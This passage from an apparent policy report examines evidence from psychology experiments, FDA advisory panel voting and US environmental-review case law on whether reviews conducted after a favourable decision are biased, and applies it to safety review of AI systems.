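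Their first study tested whether this inverse link grows stronger when people have less time to think. Fifty-four psychology students at the University of Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 activities and technologies on seven-point scales. About half had 5.2 seconds to answer each question, and the rest had no time limit. Finucane and colleagues then calculated the correlation between each student's risk and benefit ratings, leaving out cigarettes and solar power because their ratings were so extreme. A correlation of −1 is a perfect inverse link, and 0 is no link. The average was −0.45 with the time limit and −0.33 without it.

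That difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, even on a one-sided test. A comparison across students gave a clearer result, with the link between seeing more benefit and seeing less risk stronger under time pressure for 19 of the 23 items. Students under time pressure were only about a second faster per rating (about 4.4 seconds, compared with 5.5), so neither group did anything like a safety review. Finucane and colleagues had some students rate risk first and others benefit first, which is the comparison needed to assess benefit-first screening, but they do not report whether the order made a difference.

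An inverse correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit doesn't prove bias. In *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020) had 575 young Swedish adults rate 64 activities, including playing chess, skydiving and taking ecstasy. One group rated only risk, another rated only benefit, and a third rated both. The correlation between average risk and average benefit was −0.86 when different people rated each and −0.85 when the same people rated both, so the link does not depend on asking one person both questions. Skagerlund and colleagues take this as support for the affect heuristic. But taking ecstasy may be both riskier and less beneficial than reading a book, and a list with many such items would produce an inverse correlation even among sensible people.

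An experiment can avoid this difficulty by changing what people know about benefit and then measuring how they judge risk. Finucane and colleagues did this in their second study, with students at the University of Oregon (213 by one count in the paper, 219 by another). The students rated the risk and benefit of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each, and rated them again. One group read about large benefits, with no mention of risk. For example, they read that nuclear power does not depend on shrinking supplies of fossil fuel or on imported oil. The other three groups read, respectively, that the benefit was low, the risk was high, and the risk was low.

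Reading about only a technology's risks or only its benefits generally changed judgements of the other quality too. After students read that nuclear power has a good safety record, their average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61 and their average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02. Across three technologies and four kinds of text, ratings of the unmentioned quality moved in the predicted direction in ten of 12 comparisons. Both exceptions involved texts about low benefit.

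Individual students were much less predictable than the averages. The texts moved the targeted rating in the intended direction in only half of the 657 trials. In that half, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% of the time and moved the opposite way 23% of the time.

Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second study once with Americans and once with Britons, and analysed data from 1,552 people in all. They used the original texts, registered their plans in advance and applied stricter statistics. Their results follow, in points on the ten-point scale.

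| What the text stressed | What people judged without new information | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| High benefit | Risk | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | −0.14 |
| High risk | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | +0.74 |

The high-benefit row is the relevant one for safety reviewers in a benefit-first system, since every candidate they see has already been judged beneficial. The drop of 0.62 may slightly overstate the effect of good news, because no group read a neutral text and people may change their answers a little when asked twice. Risk ratings also fell by 0.14 among people who read about low benefits, which is roughly how much of the change had nothing to do with good news. Subtracting that gives a more cautious estimate of 0.48.

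Lowering risk ratings by half a point would not change most verdicts. Suppose a reviewer rejects anything with a risk above 6. After a favourable first verdict, a candidate she would otherwise have rated 8 still fails, but one she would have rated 6.3 now passes. The harm therefore depends on how many candidates fall just above the cutoff, which can't be estimated from ratings of three familiar technologies.

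If people judged risk purely by overall feeling, learning that natural gas has few uses should have made it seem more dangerous, but it did not. Efendić and colleagues suggest that such news may not stir much feeling, or that people realise that useless technologies are seldom very risky. Likewise, a doctor who hears that the hospital's benefit screen rejected a chatbot because it saved too little time would probably not think it any riskier than before, and so would have no new reason to avoid using it on his phone.

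The last row supports the suspicion that a clean safety report would make people judge benefits more generously. Good news about safety raised judged benefit by 0.74 points, slightly more than good news about benefit lowered judged risk. Reviewing safety first would therefore shift the bias to judgments of benefit, though most of the resulting mistakes would be harmless.

Neither research team showed that feeling causes these shifts, as Efendić and colleagues acknowledge. Readers might instead have reasoned that a country would not get so much of its electricity from nuclear power if the plants were very unsafe. Applying the result depends on which explanation is right. If people guessed the risk because they had only a text about benefit, they should rely on such guesses much less when they have test results, but a feeling might persist. Skagerlund and colleagues also found that the strength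 of the inverse link varied with people's cognitive reflection, their ability to notice and override a wrong first answer, so results from the general public may not apply to people who check claims for a living.

### Hearing about benefits before risks, and the reverse

In the experiments by Finucane and Efendić and their colleagues, people read about benefit or risk but not both. Safety reviewers normally learn about both, so the question is whether the order matters. Ubel and colleagues tested this in *Testing Whether Decision Aids Introduce Cognitive Biases* (2010). They gave 663 women at high risk of breast cancer a guide to tamoxifen, a drug that makes a first breast cancer less likely but can cause blood clots and other serious harm. Some read about the benefits first and others about the risks first.

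Women who read about the drug's risks first thought better of it than women who read about its benefits first, the opposite of what critics of benefit-first screening would expect. This is possibly because women who read about the risks last had them fresher in mind when they gave their opinions. The difference disappeared among women who were also told about the other health risks they faced.

Query theory predicts that a favourable first verdict will make risks harder to think of. The theory holds that people judge what something is worth by asking themselves a series of questions, and that answering the first makes it harder to think of answers to the second. Johnson, Häubl and Keinan tested this in *Aspects of Endowment* (2007) with coffee mugs. People who own a mug usually demand far more money for it than other people would give up to get one. Owners tend to think first of reasons to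 keep the mug, and non-owners think first of reasons to prefer the money. When the researchers had people list the two kinds of reason in the opposite order, the price gap disappeared.

If the same thing happens with risk, someone who has just listed six advantages of a triage tool will think of fewer ways it could hurt a patient. But this interference happens within one person's memory, so query theory gives little reason to worry about a safety committee that had no part in the benefit screen. It gives more reason to worry when the same people weigh both, discussing benefits first and risks afterwards.

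In experiments from the 1990s onwards, Russo and colleagues studied how people judge new information when they already have a favourite. They described two options, such as two restaurants, one feature at a time. After each feature, participants said how strongly it favoured either option and which option was now ahead. A control group rated the same features without choosing between two options. Compared with the control group, participants who were choosing rated new information as more favourable to whichever option was ahead, even when the information favoured neither. The team later found this distortion among professional auditors and salespeople as well as students.

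In *Choosing an Inferior Alternative* (2006), Russo, Carlson and Meloy found out which option each person considered worse, then presented that option's best feature at the start. This gave the worse option an early lead, and people chose it more often than they otherwise would have.

Russo's participants formed an opinion partway through the evidence, whereas the women in the tamoxifen study did not need to form one until the end. That may be why the first piece of information had more influence in Russo's study and the last had more in the tamoxifen study. Benefit-first screening also produces a verdict partway through the evidence, so Russo's results are the more worrying comparison. However, his participants were protecting a favourite they had chosen themselves, while safety reviewers receive a verdict that someone else reached.

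Other people's opinions can also influence a judgement. Klein and colleagues replicated the finding that people agree more with a sentence praising occasional rebellion when experimenters attribute it to George Washington than when they attribute it to Osama bin Laden. This shows that the source of an opinion matters. But few safety reviewers see such a sharp contrast between their colleagues, so the experiment is little help in estimating how much a respected innovation committee could sway them.

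### Defending a decision already made

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to put more into a failing project because of what one has already put in. It differs from the hospital's cancellation fee, which was a real cost of refusing. In the classic experiment, described in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Staw asked 240 business students to play an executive dividing research money between two divisions of a company. Some chose which division would get the first $10 million, while others learned that a predecessor had chosen. The students then heard how that division had performed and decided how much of another $20 million to give it.

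Students who had picked a division that later did badly gave it about $13 million on average. The other three groups each averaged below $10 million, including the group whose predecessor had picked the failing division. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman and colleagues, 2012) reviewed the research that followed and also found that people escalate their commitment more when they are responsible for the original decision. Klein and colleagues also replicated a simpler, related effect, in which people say they are more likely to sit through a football match in freezing weather if they paid for the ticket than if they got it free.

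These results are encouraging for institutions that separate their two reviews. A safety committee that had no say in the benefit verdict is like Staw's students who inherited a predecessor's failing choice and showed no special attachment to it. *Escalation at the Credit Window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) provides some evidence from real organisations. It followed 132 Californian banks over nine years and found that they recognised and wrote off more bad loans after their senior managers changed, but not after their outside directors changed. The new managers may have judged the loans more clearly, but they may also have been glad to record the losses while they could still blame someone else. Banks with bad loans may also be more likely to replace their managers.

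A new decision-maker is not always detached from the earlier decision. In *Vicarious Entrapment* (2009), Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky found that people who took over a failing investment put more money into it if they felt connected to the person who had started it, for example because they had considered that person's point of view. Many safety reviewers have worked for years beside the people whose projects they examine. When the same officials make a commitment and write the review, the review lacks even the partial protection of a new decision-maker. In *Metcalf v. Daley*, a US appeals court inferred that an early commitment had probably slanted the environmental review that followed.

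Other professionals tend to go against their last decision. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue studied asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy* (2016). US asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant if they had approved the previous one. Umpires were about 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike if their previous call had been a strike, even for pitches in the same place. The effect was stronger after a run of similar decisions and weaker among more experienced people. Chen and colleagues think people expect good and bad cases to alternate more often than they do, and so become suspicious of a streak.

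The same person made those decisions about different cases, whereas different people give the benefit and safety verdicts on a single case. The finding therefore undermines the general idea that one yes leads to another, but it is not direct evidence against the idea that a favourable benefit verdict makes safety reviewers more lenient. It also suggests that a safety committee working through a list may be unfairly hard on the fifth tool after clearing four in a row, or too lenient after rejecting four.

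### What happened when drug panels stopped voting in turn

The best evidence on experts who judge safety comes from the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). These panels of outside doctors, scientists, and patient and consumer representatives advise the agency on difficult applications, usually after a day of presentations and discussion. Until 2007, members voted aloud in turn. When the chairman of a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx asked Dr Katona to go first, she replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." In August 2007, the FDA switched to simultaneous voting so that members couldn't hear each other's votes before casting their own.

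*Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) covers 10,466 votes on 813 questions from meetings between 1996 and 2014. Under the older system of sequential voting, 48% of questions ended in a unanimous vote, compared with 29% under simultaneous voting. Votes in favour of the product were also slightly more common under sequential voting, at 66% compared with 61%.

Unanimity might have fallen because the later drugs were more controversial, not because members had previously been copying one another. Newham and Midjord therefore built a statistical model of how members vote. In the model, each member has a private opinion, which is right about 80% of the time. Some members vote on that opinion alone, and others also consider the votes they have heard. They estimated how common each type is partly from the exact order of the votes and from the simultaneous meetings, where members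 cannot copy one another.

By this estimate, about half of the members took earlier votes into account. Usually this did not change their votes, because the earlier votes agreed with what they already thought. In about 9% of sequential votes, a member voted differently than they otherwise would have. Temporary members were more easily influenced than regular ones (55% paid attention to earlier votes, compared with 38%), and patient representatives were the least easily influenced. In the model, sequential voting reduced a panel's accuracy most when members' private information was poor.

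The 9% includes votes that earlier speakers swayed in either direction. Two worried opening speakers could make a panel too cautious, and two enthusiastic ones could lead it to approve. In a benefit-first system, safety reviewers always receive a favourable benefit verdict, so any influence would push nearly every case the same way.

A later study of the same change, Chan and Markou's *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, attributes most of the drop in unanimity to broader discussion instead. Chan and Markou analysed 1,091 voting questions from 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016. They used software to measure how widely the words in each transcript ranged in meaning, as a sign of how many different topics the members had raised. After the change, discussions became broader, members put more of their questions to one another by name, and speaking time was more evenly spread.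 The breadth of discussion explained slightly more than half of the fall in unanimous votes, and the remainder was too small to distinguish from chance.

Their explanation is that members who expect to hear other people's votes can put less effort into the discussion, whereas members who must vote without hearing them have to find out what their colleagues know. If this is right, the 9% figure should be treated with some caution, because Newham and Midjord's model does not allow for members being better informed under the new rule. The explanation also suggests that safety reviewers may ask fewer questions when they know a benefit committee has already examined a product. A count of changed votes would miss this harm, because the reviewers would never have formed a contrary opinion.

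Panels also seem to have made better recommendations after the change. Chan and Markou looked at drugs that both the panel and the FDA had approved. Manufacturers or the FDA later withdrew 6 of the 70 drugs approved under the old system for safety or effectiveness reasons, and 5 of the 145 approved under the new one. Among drugs first sold without a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind, 14 of the 43 approved under the old system later received one, compared with 6 of the 68 approved under the new. The panels' approval rate rose slightly, from 67% to 72%, so they did not achieve this by rejecting more drugs.

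Comparing drugs reviewed before and after the voting change has weaknesses. Drugs from later meetings had been on sale for less time, so problems had less time to emerge. When Chan and Markou adjusted for that, the fall in new boxed warnings remained, but the fall in withdrawals could have been chance. Every panel changed its voting method on the same day, which leaves no unchanged group for comparison, and the FDA was tightening its conflict-of-interest rules in the same period. Nobody can count the good drugs that panels wrongly turned down, because those drugs rarely reach patients.

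One result does not fit the idea that members copy earlier votes. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?* examined a panel that reviews heart and circulation devices, using votes from 1997 to 2005. Members seated where they spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority. If members simply followed the votes before them, late speakers should have joined the majority more often. However, the study left out unanimous votes, which would include any vote where everyone followed the first speaker. Late speakers were also in the minority more often when members voted simultaneously, so something about the discussion must have contributed too.

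### How far this applies to people who review AI

Most of the evidence on anchoring and affect comes from students, online volunteers and other laypeople who had nothing at stake. Ubel's participants were patients facing a real decision, but they were not experts either. Studies of professionals (auditors, bank managers, judges, loan officers, umpires and drug panellists) have had mixed results, and none tested what happens when experts learn that a product is valuable and then judge how dangerous it is.

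The drug panels come closest, since they often vote in one meeting on whether a product works, whether it is safe and whether its benefits outweigh its risks. The transcripts are public, so someone could compare meetings where the effectiveness vote came before the safety vote with meetings where it came after. Chan and Markou controlled for the type of question and checked that their results held using only the first round of votes, but they were studying the voting method and did not make this comparison.

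The effect would probably be smaller among AI safety reviewers than among the people who read about natural gas, because reviewers know more, have more time and usually have direct evidence about risk. If the half-point shift came mainly from people guessing without other information, most of it could disappear among reviewers.

Other features of safety review at AI companies could strengthen the influence of a favourable first verdict. Evidence about the dangers of a new AI system is often ambiguous, and in Newham and Midjord's model, earlier opinions do the most harm when private information is weak. A company's safety staff also have to keep working with the product team, whereas drug panellists are outsiders. Chan and Markou suggest that disagreeing may have worse consequences for members of permanent committees. Real cases cannot isolate the influence of the first verdict, because several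 pressures usually act at once. They did in 2025, when OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model after encouraging user tests and despite the doubts of some expert testers.

No published experiment seems to have varied the order in which AI safety reviewers see benefits and risks. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could give every reviewer the same technical evidence about systems with known hazards, and randomly assign whether the file opens with a favourable benefit verdict, an unfavourable one or none. They would measure the share of hazards that reviewers find, which matters more than a rating on a ten-point scale. They could also count the questions reviewers ask, to see whether a favourable verdict makes them less curious.

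The number of reviews an experiment needs depends on how much a favourable verdict lowers detection. If it cut detection from 90% to 70%, about 60 independent reviews in each group would give an 80% chance of noticing the difference. If it cut detection only to 85%, each group would need nearly 700 for the same chance. A single company could run the smaller experiment with its own staff and a few contractors, but the larger one would probably need several companies to pool their reviewers.

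## What has environmental law learned about reviews that follow a decision?

For about fifty years, American judges have had to decide whether officials can fairly review a project they have already promised to support. The main lesson of their rulings is that the review has to happen while the deciding body can still refuse. But judges disagree about how to tell when refusal is no longer possible, and nobody has good figures on how much a late review distorts a decision. Since 2025, the Supreme Court and the government have also weakened the rules that pushed agencies to start reviews early.

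### What the National Environmental Policy Act requires

Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) in 1969. Snowden recounts in *Judicial Review and Environmental Analysis Under NEPA* that one of its main sponsors, Senator Henry Jackson, wanted to catch harmful federal projects "before they got off the planning board". The Act covers "major Federal actions" that significantly affect the environment. Some are projects an agency carries out itself, such as a logging road. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), federal permission for someone else's project often counts too.

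An agency that doesn't know whether a project's effects will be significant writes the short form of review, an environmental assessment. If this shows no significant effects, the agency issues a "finding of no significant impact" and can go ahead. Otherwise it must write the long form, an environmental impact statement, which covers the effects and the alternatives in much more detail. Types of action that normally do little harm are exempt from both forms. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reported an official estimate that about 95% of reviews under the Act were exemptions, fewer than 5% were assessments and fewer than 1% were full impact statements.

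The Act sets the procedure and leaves the result to the agency. Some early rulings suggested that judges could block a project because it was too harmful, but Snowden describes how the Supreme Court ruled this out in a series of cases between 1976 and 1989. In the last of these, the Court wrote that the Act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". An agency can find that a project will do serious damage, decide that the benefits are worth it, and build. A judge can require the agency to do the review properly but not to reach a different decision, so the specialists who write the review are only advisers.

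The National Environmental Policy Act requires a review for a pointless dam as much as for a useful one, so formally it does not put benefit screening first. But an agency, like a company with a new product, has usually formed a favourable view before the official review starts. The courts accept this. In *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, quoted an earlier judgment that the Act "assumes as inevitable an institutional bias" in any agency that proposes a project. Congress tried to limit the effect of that bias by making agencies describe the harm publicly, so that others could object.

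### How the stated purpose decides the alternatives

A review begins with a statement of purpose and need, which explains what the agency is trying to achieve. Amendments that Congress passed in 2023 require the alternatives in an impact statement to be feasible and to meet that purpose. Whoever writes the purpose therefore has a lot of control over what the reviewers compare. If a hospital defined its purpose as installing an AI triage tool, for instance, it would compare only triage tools and never consider hiring more nurses.

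Courts have tried to stop agencies from defining a project's purpose so narrowly that only one option can meet it. In *Simmons v. US Army Corps of Engineers* (1997), a city in Illinois wanted to dam a creek to create a reservoir for itself and a neighbouring water district. The Corps accepted that the purpose was to supply both from a single source, so it studied only single sources. The appeals court rejected the impact statement because the Corps had not studied whether two smaller sources might do the job with less damage.

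Other agencies have won with purposes nearly as narrow. In *Citizens Against Burlington v. Busey* (1991), the Federal Aviation Administration was reviewing an airport expansion in Toledo, Ohio, for a cargo company. It defined its goal as helping to launch a new cargo hub there, so it studied only two options in detail: approving the expansion and doing nothing. A divided appeals court upheld this. The Supreme Court had also been lenient in 1978, when it ruled that regulators licensing a nuclear power plant did not have to discuss energy conservation as an alternative.

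This problem is separate from bias, and an earlier review doesn't necessarily solve it. Even impartial reviewers who start on the first day will miss the safer option if the purpose they are given already excludes it.

### When a plan becomes a commitment

A review can come too early as well as too late. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), environmental groups wanted an impact statement on coal development across the Northern Great Plains, a region covering parts of four states. Federal agencies were studying the region and considering individual mines, but none had proposed a plan for the whole area. The appeals court thought judges could sometimes order an agency to begin a statement while the agency was still considering a programme. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that an agency must have its statement ready when it makes a recommendation or report on a proposal, and that nobody can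 define the statement's subject until there is a proposal.

This rule is sensible, because reviewing every idea that officials discuss would waste a lot of effort. But it leaves the period before the proposal largely unsupervised, when officials can compare options, talk to companies and make up their minds. Justice Marshall, who dissented in part, wanted judges to be able to step in sooner.

*Thomas v. Peterson* (1985) shows how work done before a review can change its outcome. The Forest Service planned to build a road so that it could sell timber, and to study the environmental effects of the sales after the road was built. The Ninth Circuit ordered the agency to consider the effects of the road and the sales together before building, because building the road "swings the balance decidedly in favor of timber sales".

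Suppose the road costs 5 units, the timber earns 10 after the cost of logging, and the logging does damage worth 7. Together, the road and the logging lose 2 units, so the Forest Service should do neither. Once the road is built, its cost has already been spent, so logging gains 3 units and an honest, competent reviewer would recommend it.

In *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989), Judge Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, considered whether construction of a cargo port on an island in Maine should stop while the courts decided if the agencies had reviewed the plan properly. He reasoned that continuing could do irreparable harm even if the agencies could write a better impact statement later, because a later statement is less likely to change anything. As work proceeds, officials, contractors and local people come to depend on the project, and officials are less willing to tear down something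 nearly finished than something barely begun. The harm is the extra risk that they will stay with a bad choice. Breyer was reasoning from how he expected bureaucracies to behave, though the experiments on escalation of commitment point the same way for people who made the original choice themselves.

The Ninth Circuit turned this concern into a test. An agency must complete its review before it makes an "irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources", which is the legal version of the point of commitment. *Conner v. Burford* (1988) applied the test to oil and gas leases. The government could postpone the full review until after signing a lease if it could still refuse permission to drill, but not if the lease allowed the company to build roads and drill without further approval.

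That test works well for a lease, where a lawyer can read the contract and see who has the right to refuse. It is much harder to apply when officials keep the legal right to refuse but have made a promise they would be embarrassed to break.

### The promise to the Makah

The Makah, a Native American tribe on the coast of Washington State, had hunted whales for about 1,500 years, and an 1855 treaty protected their right to do so. They stopped in the 1920s because commercial whalers had almost wiped out the gray whale. In 1994 the US government took the eastern Pacific population off its endangered species list, and the tribe decided to start hunting again. The tribe needed a quota from the International Whaling Commission and asked the US government to help.

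The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the agency responsible for whaling, agreed in 1995 to work with the tribe. It was too late to submit a formal request at that year's Commission meeting, so the American delegation announced that one would follow. After the meeting, NOAA wrote an internal report on whether the government should support the proposal. In the proposal's favour, officials noted that the tribe had a well-documented history of depending on gray whales and could benefit from hunting again. They also warned that other tribes might ask for the same thing. NOAA did not begin an environmental assessment.

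In January 1996 a NOAA official told colleagues by email that the agencies had agreed to support a quota of five whales. On 22 March, NOAA and the tribe signed an agreement. Under it, NOAA would formally propose a quota to the Commission once the tribe had prepared an adequate statement of need, and would also help to manage the hunt. The tribe wrote its statement, and the United States made the proposal that June but then withdrew it because it could not get the required three-quarters of the votes.

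NOAA had still not prepared an environmental assessment in June 1997, when a lawyer for two animal protection groups wrote to complain. NOAA replied in July that it would prepare one, and a draft was ready 28 days later. On 13 October NOAA signed a second agreement with the Makah tribe, and on 17 October it published the final assessment, with a finding of no significant impact. At its annual meeting, which opened the next day, the International Whaling Commission approved a quota that the Makah would share with an indigenous group in Siberia, on the assumption that the Makah would take about four whales a year.

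Opponents of the hunt, including Congressman Jack Metcalf, sued the day the assessment came out. They lost in the district court but won on appeal in June 2000, by two votes to one.

### The majority: the answer came before the question

Judge Trott, writing for the majority, concluded that NOAA committed itself in March 1996, when it signed the first agreement. If NOAA had later discovered that the hunt would do significant harm, it might have had to break its contract. He noted that NOAA could have avoided this by making its promise depend on the assessment's outcome.

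Trott thought it "highly likely" that the commitment had slanted the assessment, and he had three pieces of evidence. The district judge had ruled for the government but remarked that an assessment written after so much cooperation might have "at least a subtle pro-whaling bias". The assessment described the decision still to be made as whether to support the tribe, although NOAA had promised its support 19 months earlier. It also said that appearing to withdraw support would probably lead the government into a difficult dispute with the tribe. NOAA had largely created this disadvantage of refusing through its own promise, and it now appeared in the document meant to help NOAA decide.

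The majority's ruling was narrow. An agency can't bind itself to a proposal before it finishes its review, but it can investigate an idea, support a proposal and choose a preferred option before then. The regulations of the time encouraged agencies to name their preferred option during the process. The judges did not decide whether the assessment contained any mistakes, because its timing was enough to make it unlawful.

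The judges worried that an agency already committed to its decision would just write the same assessment again, and they considered ordering a full impact statement instead. They settled for cancelling the finding, suspending the agreement and requiring a new assessment. If anyone challenged the new assessment, the government would have to prove that it was objective.

### The dissent: nobody had found a mistake

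Judge Kleinfeld thought the majority had proved only that NOAA "knew the answer it wanted before it asked the question". That is true of almost every agency that writes an assessment, because an agency has nothing to assess until there is a project it wants. In his view, a court should judge an assessment by its contents. The district judge had considered and rejected every objection to this one, and the majority had found nothing wrong with it either.

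He also predicted that if judges punish agencies for leaving a record of their preferences, officials will stop writing them down and will choose assessors who already know what answer the agency wants. Outsiders would then find the bias harder to detect.

Kleinfeld accepted the majority's test for timing but thought NOAA had passed it, although he called the issue close. Even with the government's promise of support, the tribe could not kill a whale until the Commission approved a quota and NOAA then issued regulations. The first agreement had obliged NOAA to revise its regulations within 30 days of the Commission's approval, but the second put the duty to adopt rules on the tribe alone. NOAA could still have refused. The Makah might have felt betrayed, but no court would have forced the government to allow the hunt, and he found it hard to imagine a court awarding damages.

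Kleinfeld's last objection was the cost of an earlier review, which he compared to booking the hall and paying the band before the couple are engaged. The assessment papers ran to 200 single-spaced pages, with opinions and research from expensive experts, and the Commission seemed likely to refuse the quota anyway.

The argument from scarce reviewers applies here too, because waiting for the Commission would spare NOAA an assessment whenever the Commission refused. But that saving is worthwhile only if NOAA is as willing to refuse after the Commission's approval as it was before.

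The two judges therefore used different tests for whether NOAA could still refuse. Kleinfeld asked whether the agency still had the legal power to stop the hunt, which it clearly did. Trott asked whether it had already committed itself to one answer, and he had good evidence that it had. Kleinfeld's test is easier for courts to apply consistently, but Trott's is closer to what a reviewer's colleagues would experience.

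Kleinfeld was right that the majority had no direct evidence of distortion. But the absence of visible errors in a document is weak evidence of impartiality. A finding of no significant impact depends on many judgement calls, such as which studies to trust and how much uncertainty to tolerate. Reviewers could lean slightly in one direction on every call without making an error that a judge would recognise. A judge who reads only the finished document also can't see which questions the reviewers failed to ask.

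Later events didn't settle the disagreement. The tribe had killed one whale in May 1999, while the appeal was pending. NOAA wrote a new short assessment in 2001 and again found no significant impact. In *Anderson v. Evans* (2002), the same appeals court ordered a full impact statement because the hunt's effect on the small group of whales that spend the summer in the area was too uncertain for a short assessment. NOAA finished that statement in 2023, and in 2024 it approved a hunt of up to 25 whales over ten years, with detailed restrictions. Anyone who suspected NOAA of bias can point out that its second short assessment also failed to examine a difficult question closely enough, while anyone who agreed with Kleinfeld can point out that NOAA still approved a hunt after more than two decades of extra process.

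### How often do assessments change or stop a project?

There is no reliable count of environmental reviews that follow a decision. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2014 that the federal government lacked complete figures even for the total number of reviews, and that most evidence about their benefits was qualitative.

In his dissent, Kleinfeld thought that assessments seldom persuade the officials who started a project, because policy choices are among the hardest things in government to change. He thought they do more good by informing everyone else. Opponents organise around them, Congress may read them, and the agency may learn something that leads it to modify the project. On this view, a late review can still be useful, mainly by giving outsiders information to use against the agency, so it would do much less in a private company that keeps its reviews confidential.

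The Makah case may include one such modification. Between the draft assessment in August 1997 and the final version in October, NOAA and the tribe amended their agreement to confine the hunt to the open ocean. The court thought this change was apparently meant to steer hunters towards migrating whales and away from the summer residents. The assessment, or the complaint that prompted it, may have changed the hunt well after the point of commitment. A researcher who counted only cancelled projects would record no effect from this review.

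Even a perfect count of cancellations would be hard to interpret, because it would leave out projects dropped before formal assessment. Two agencies might each start with 100 proposed projects. The first looks at environmental effects early, drops 20 projects, and then formally assesses and approves the other 80. The second promises to support all 100, assesses them afterwards and cancels 2. Their formal records would show no cancellations at the first agency and two at the second, even though environmental concerns stopped ten times as many projects at the first.

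Researchers could measure bias by comparing what assessments predicted with what happened after construction. If early promises slant assessments, those that agencies wrote after making a promise should underestimate the damage more often than those they wrote before making one. Researchers would have to allow for the possibility that agencies make early promises mostly for projects they have good reason to think harmless. Court records are a poor substitute for this comparison because judges examine only the assessments that somebody could afford to challenge, which leaves unknown how many of the others were wrong.

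### How the rules loosened in 2025 and 2026

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (May 2025) concerned a planned railway of about 85 miles that would carry crude oil out of a basin in Utah. The federal board that approves railways had written an impact statement, but it had not examined in detail the extra drilling at one end of the line or the extra refining at the other, so an appeals court threw out parts of the statement and of the approval. All eight Supreme Court justices who took part sided with the railway.

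Five of the justices went further than the case needed. As the Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025) explains, they held that an agency does not have to study the effects of separate projects, even when those effects are foreseeable and would not happen without the project under review. They also told judges to show "substantial deference" to an agency's choices about the scope and detail of its review, including its choice of feasible alternatives. The other three would have ruled only that the board had no authority to reject the railway because of what it would carry.

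The broader ruling could weaken *Thomas v. Peterson*, because the Forest Service might now argue that a future timber sale is a separate project from the road that makes it possible. The Congressional Research Service regards this as a possible but not certain departure from the old rule against splitting projects, because the majority acknowledged a grey area. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) also leaves open whether the Court clarified the existing standard or invented a new one. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality took the broad view in September 2025, when it issued non-binding guidance that agencies need consider only the "proposed action at hand", according to Harvard Law School's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*.

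Deference also makes a slanted assessment harder to challenge. If judges have to accept any reasonable choice about what to study, a reviewer who makes every close call in the project's favour is fairly safe from challenge. A rule about timing would then be more useful, since a judge can enforce it by comparing the dates of the contract and the assessment, without second-guessing experts.

But the government has removed the rules that approach relied on. In *Metcalf*, the majority took the duty to begin "at the earliest possible time" from regulations that the Council on Environmental Quality had issued in 1978, which bound every federal agency. President Trump revoked the order behind those regulations in January 2025, and the Council then concluded that it probably lacked the power to issue binding rules. The Council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations*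 (2026) made the repeal final on 8 January 2026. The Council had received some 108,000 public comments, about 90,000 of them form letters, but did not change its position.

The law firm Pillsbury points out that each agency's own procedures are now the main framework. Some may still have reviews start early, and others may not. The Act still requires agencies to evaluate the effects before they finalise an action, which is closer to Kleinfeld's position than to Trott's. But a court could still apply the commitment test, because the test's wording comes from the Act's list of what an impact statement must describe.

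The penalty for a bad review may also be lighter. In *Metcalf*, the court suspended the agreement with the tribe until NOAA had done a new assessment. According to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, the Supreme Court noted in *Seven County* that a judge who sends a review back does not always have to cancel the project's approval in the meantime. The process that worried Breyer continues if construction goes on while the agency corrects the review.

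On 3 December 2026 President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* (2026) calls it the biggest overhaul of federal permitting in decades. The reported changes mostly concern time limits on reviews and lawsuits, not how early a review must begin. While the bill was still in the Senate, *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle* (Jones, 2026) reported that it would tighten review timelines and that critics feared less scrutiny of environmental harm. Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026) reports that opponents of an energy project now have 150 days to sue, down from years.

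A deadline like that would not have stopped the Makah hunt's opponents, who sued within hours of the assessment. It would be a bigger obstacle for people who learn only later that an agency had made up its mind in advance. The plaintiffs in *Metcalf* learned only through a freedom of information request that the government held relevant records it had not given the court, and such requests can easily take longer than 150 days.

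## What does drug approval show about testing for promise and for harm?

Drug developers alternate between testing for promise and testing for harm, and the first tests for harm come before any person takes the drug. This prevents much of the damage that can happen before a safety review. But it leaves little safety evidence on drugs that fail early, and even successful drugs go on sale before anyone can know their rare side effects. Drugs that officials single out as promising tend to receive more safety warnings later. The evidence suggests that limited testing contributes more to this than lenient reviewers do, though nobody has separated the two effects.

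### From potency to large trials

Chemists usually begin with a protein involved in a disease and test thousands of compounds to see which affect it. This step screens for benefit first, because chemists keep the potent compounds and drop the weak ones before anyone finds out whether the weak ones are poisonous.

Toxicity tests come next. Researchers use cells to check whether a compound damages DNA or blocks an electrical channel that keeps the heart in rhythm. They then give it to animals, normally one rodent species and one non-rodent species. In the United States, the company sends the results to the FDA, which has 30 days to stop the first human trial.

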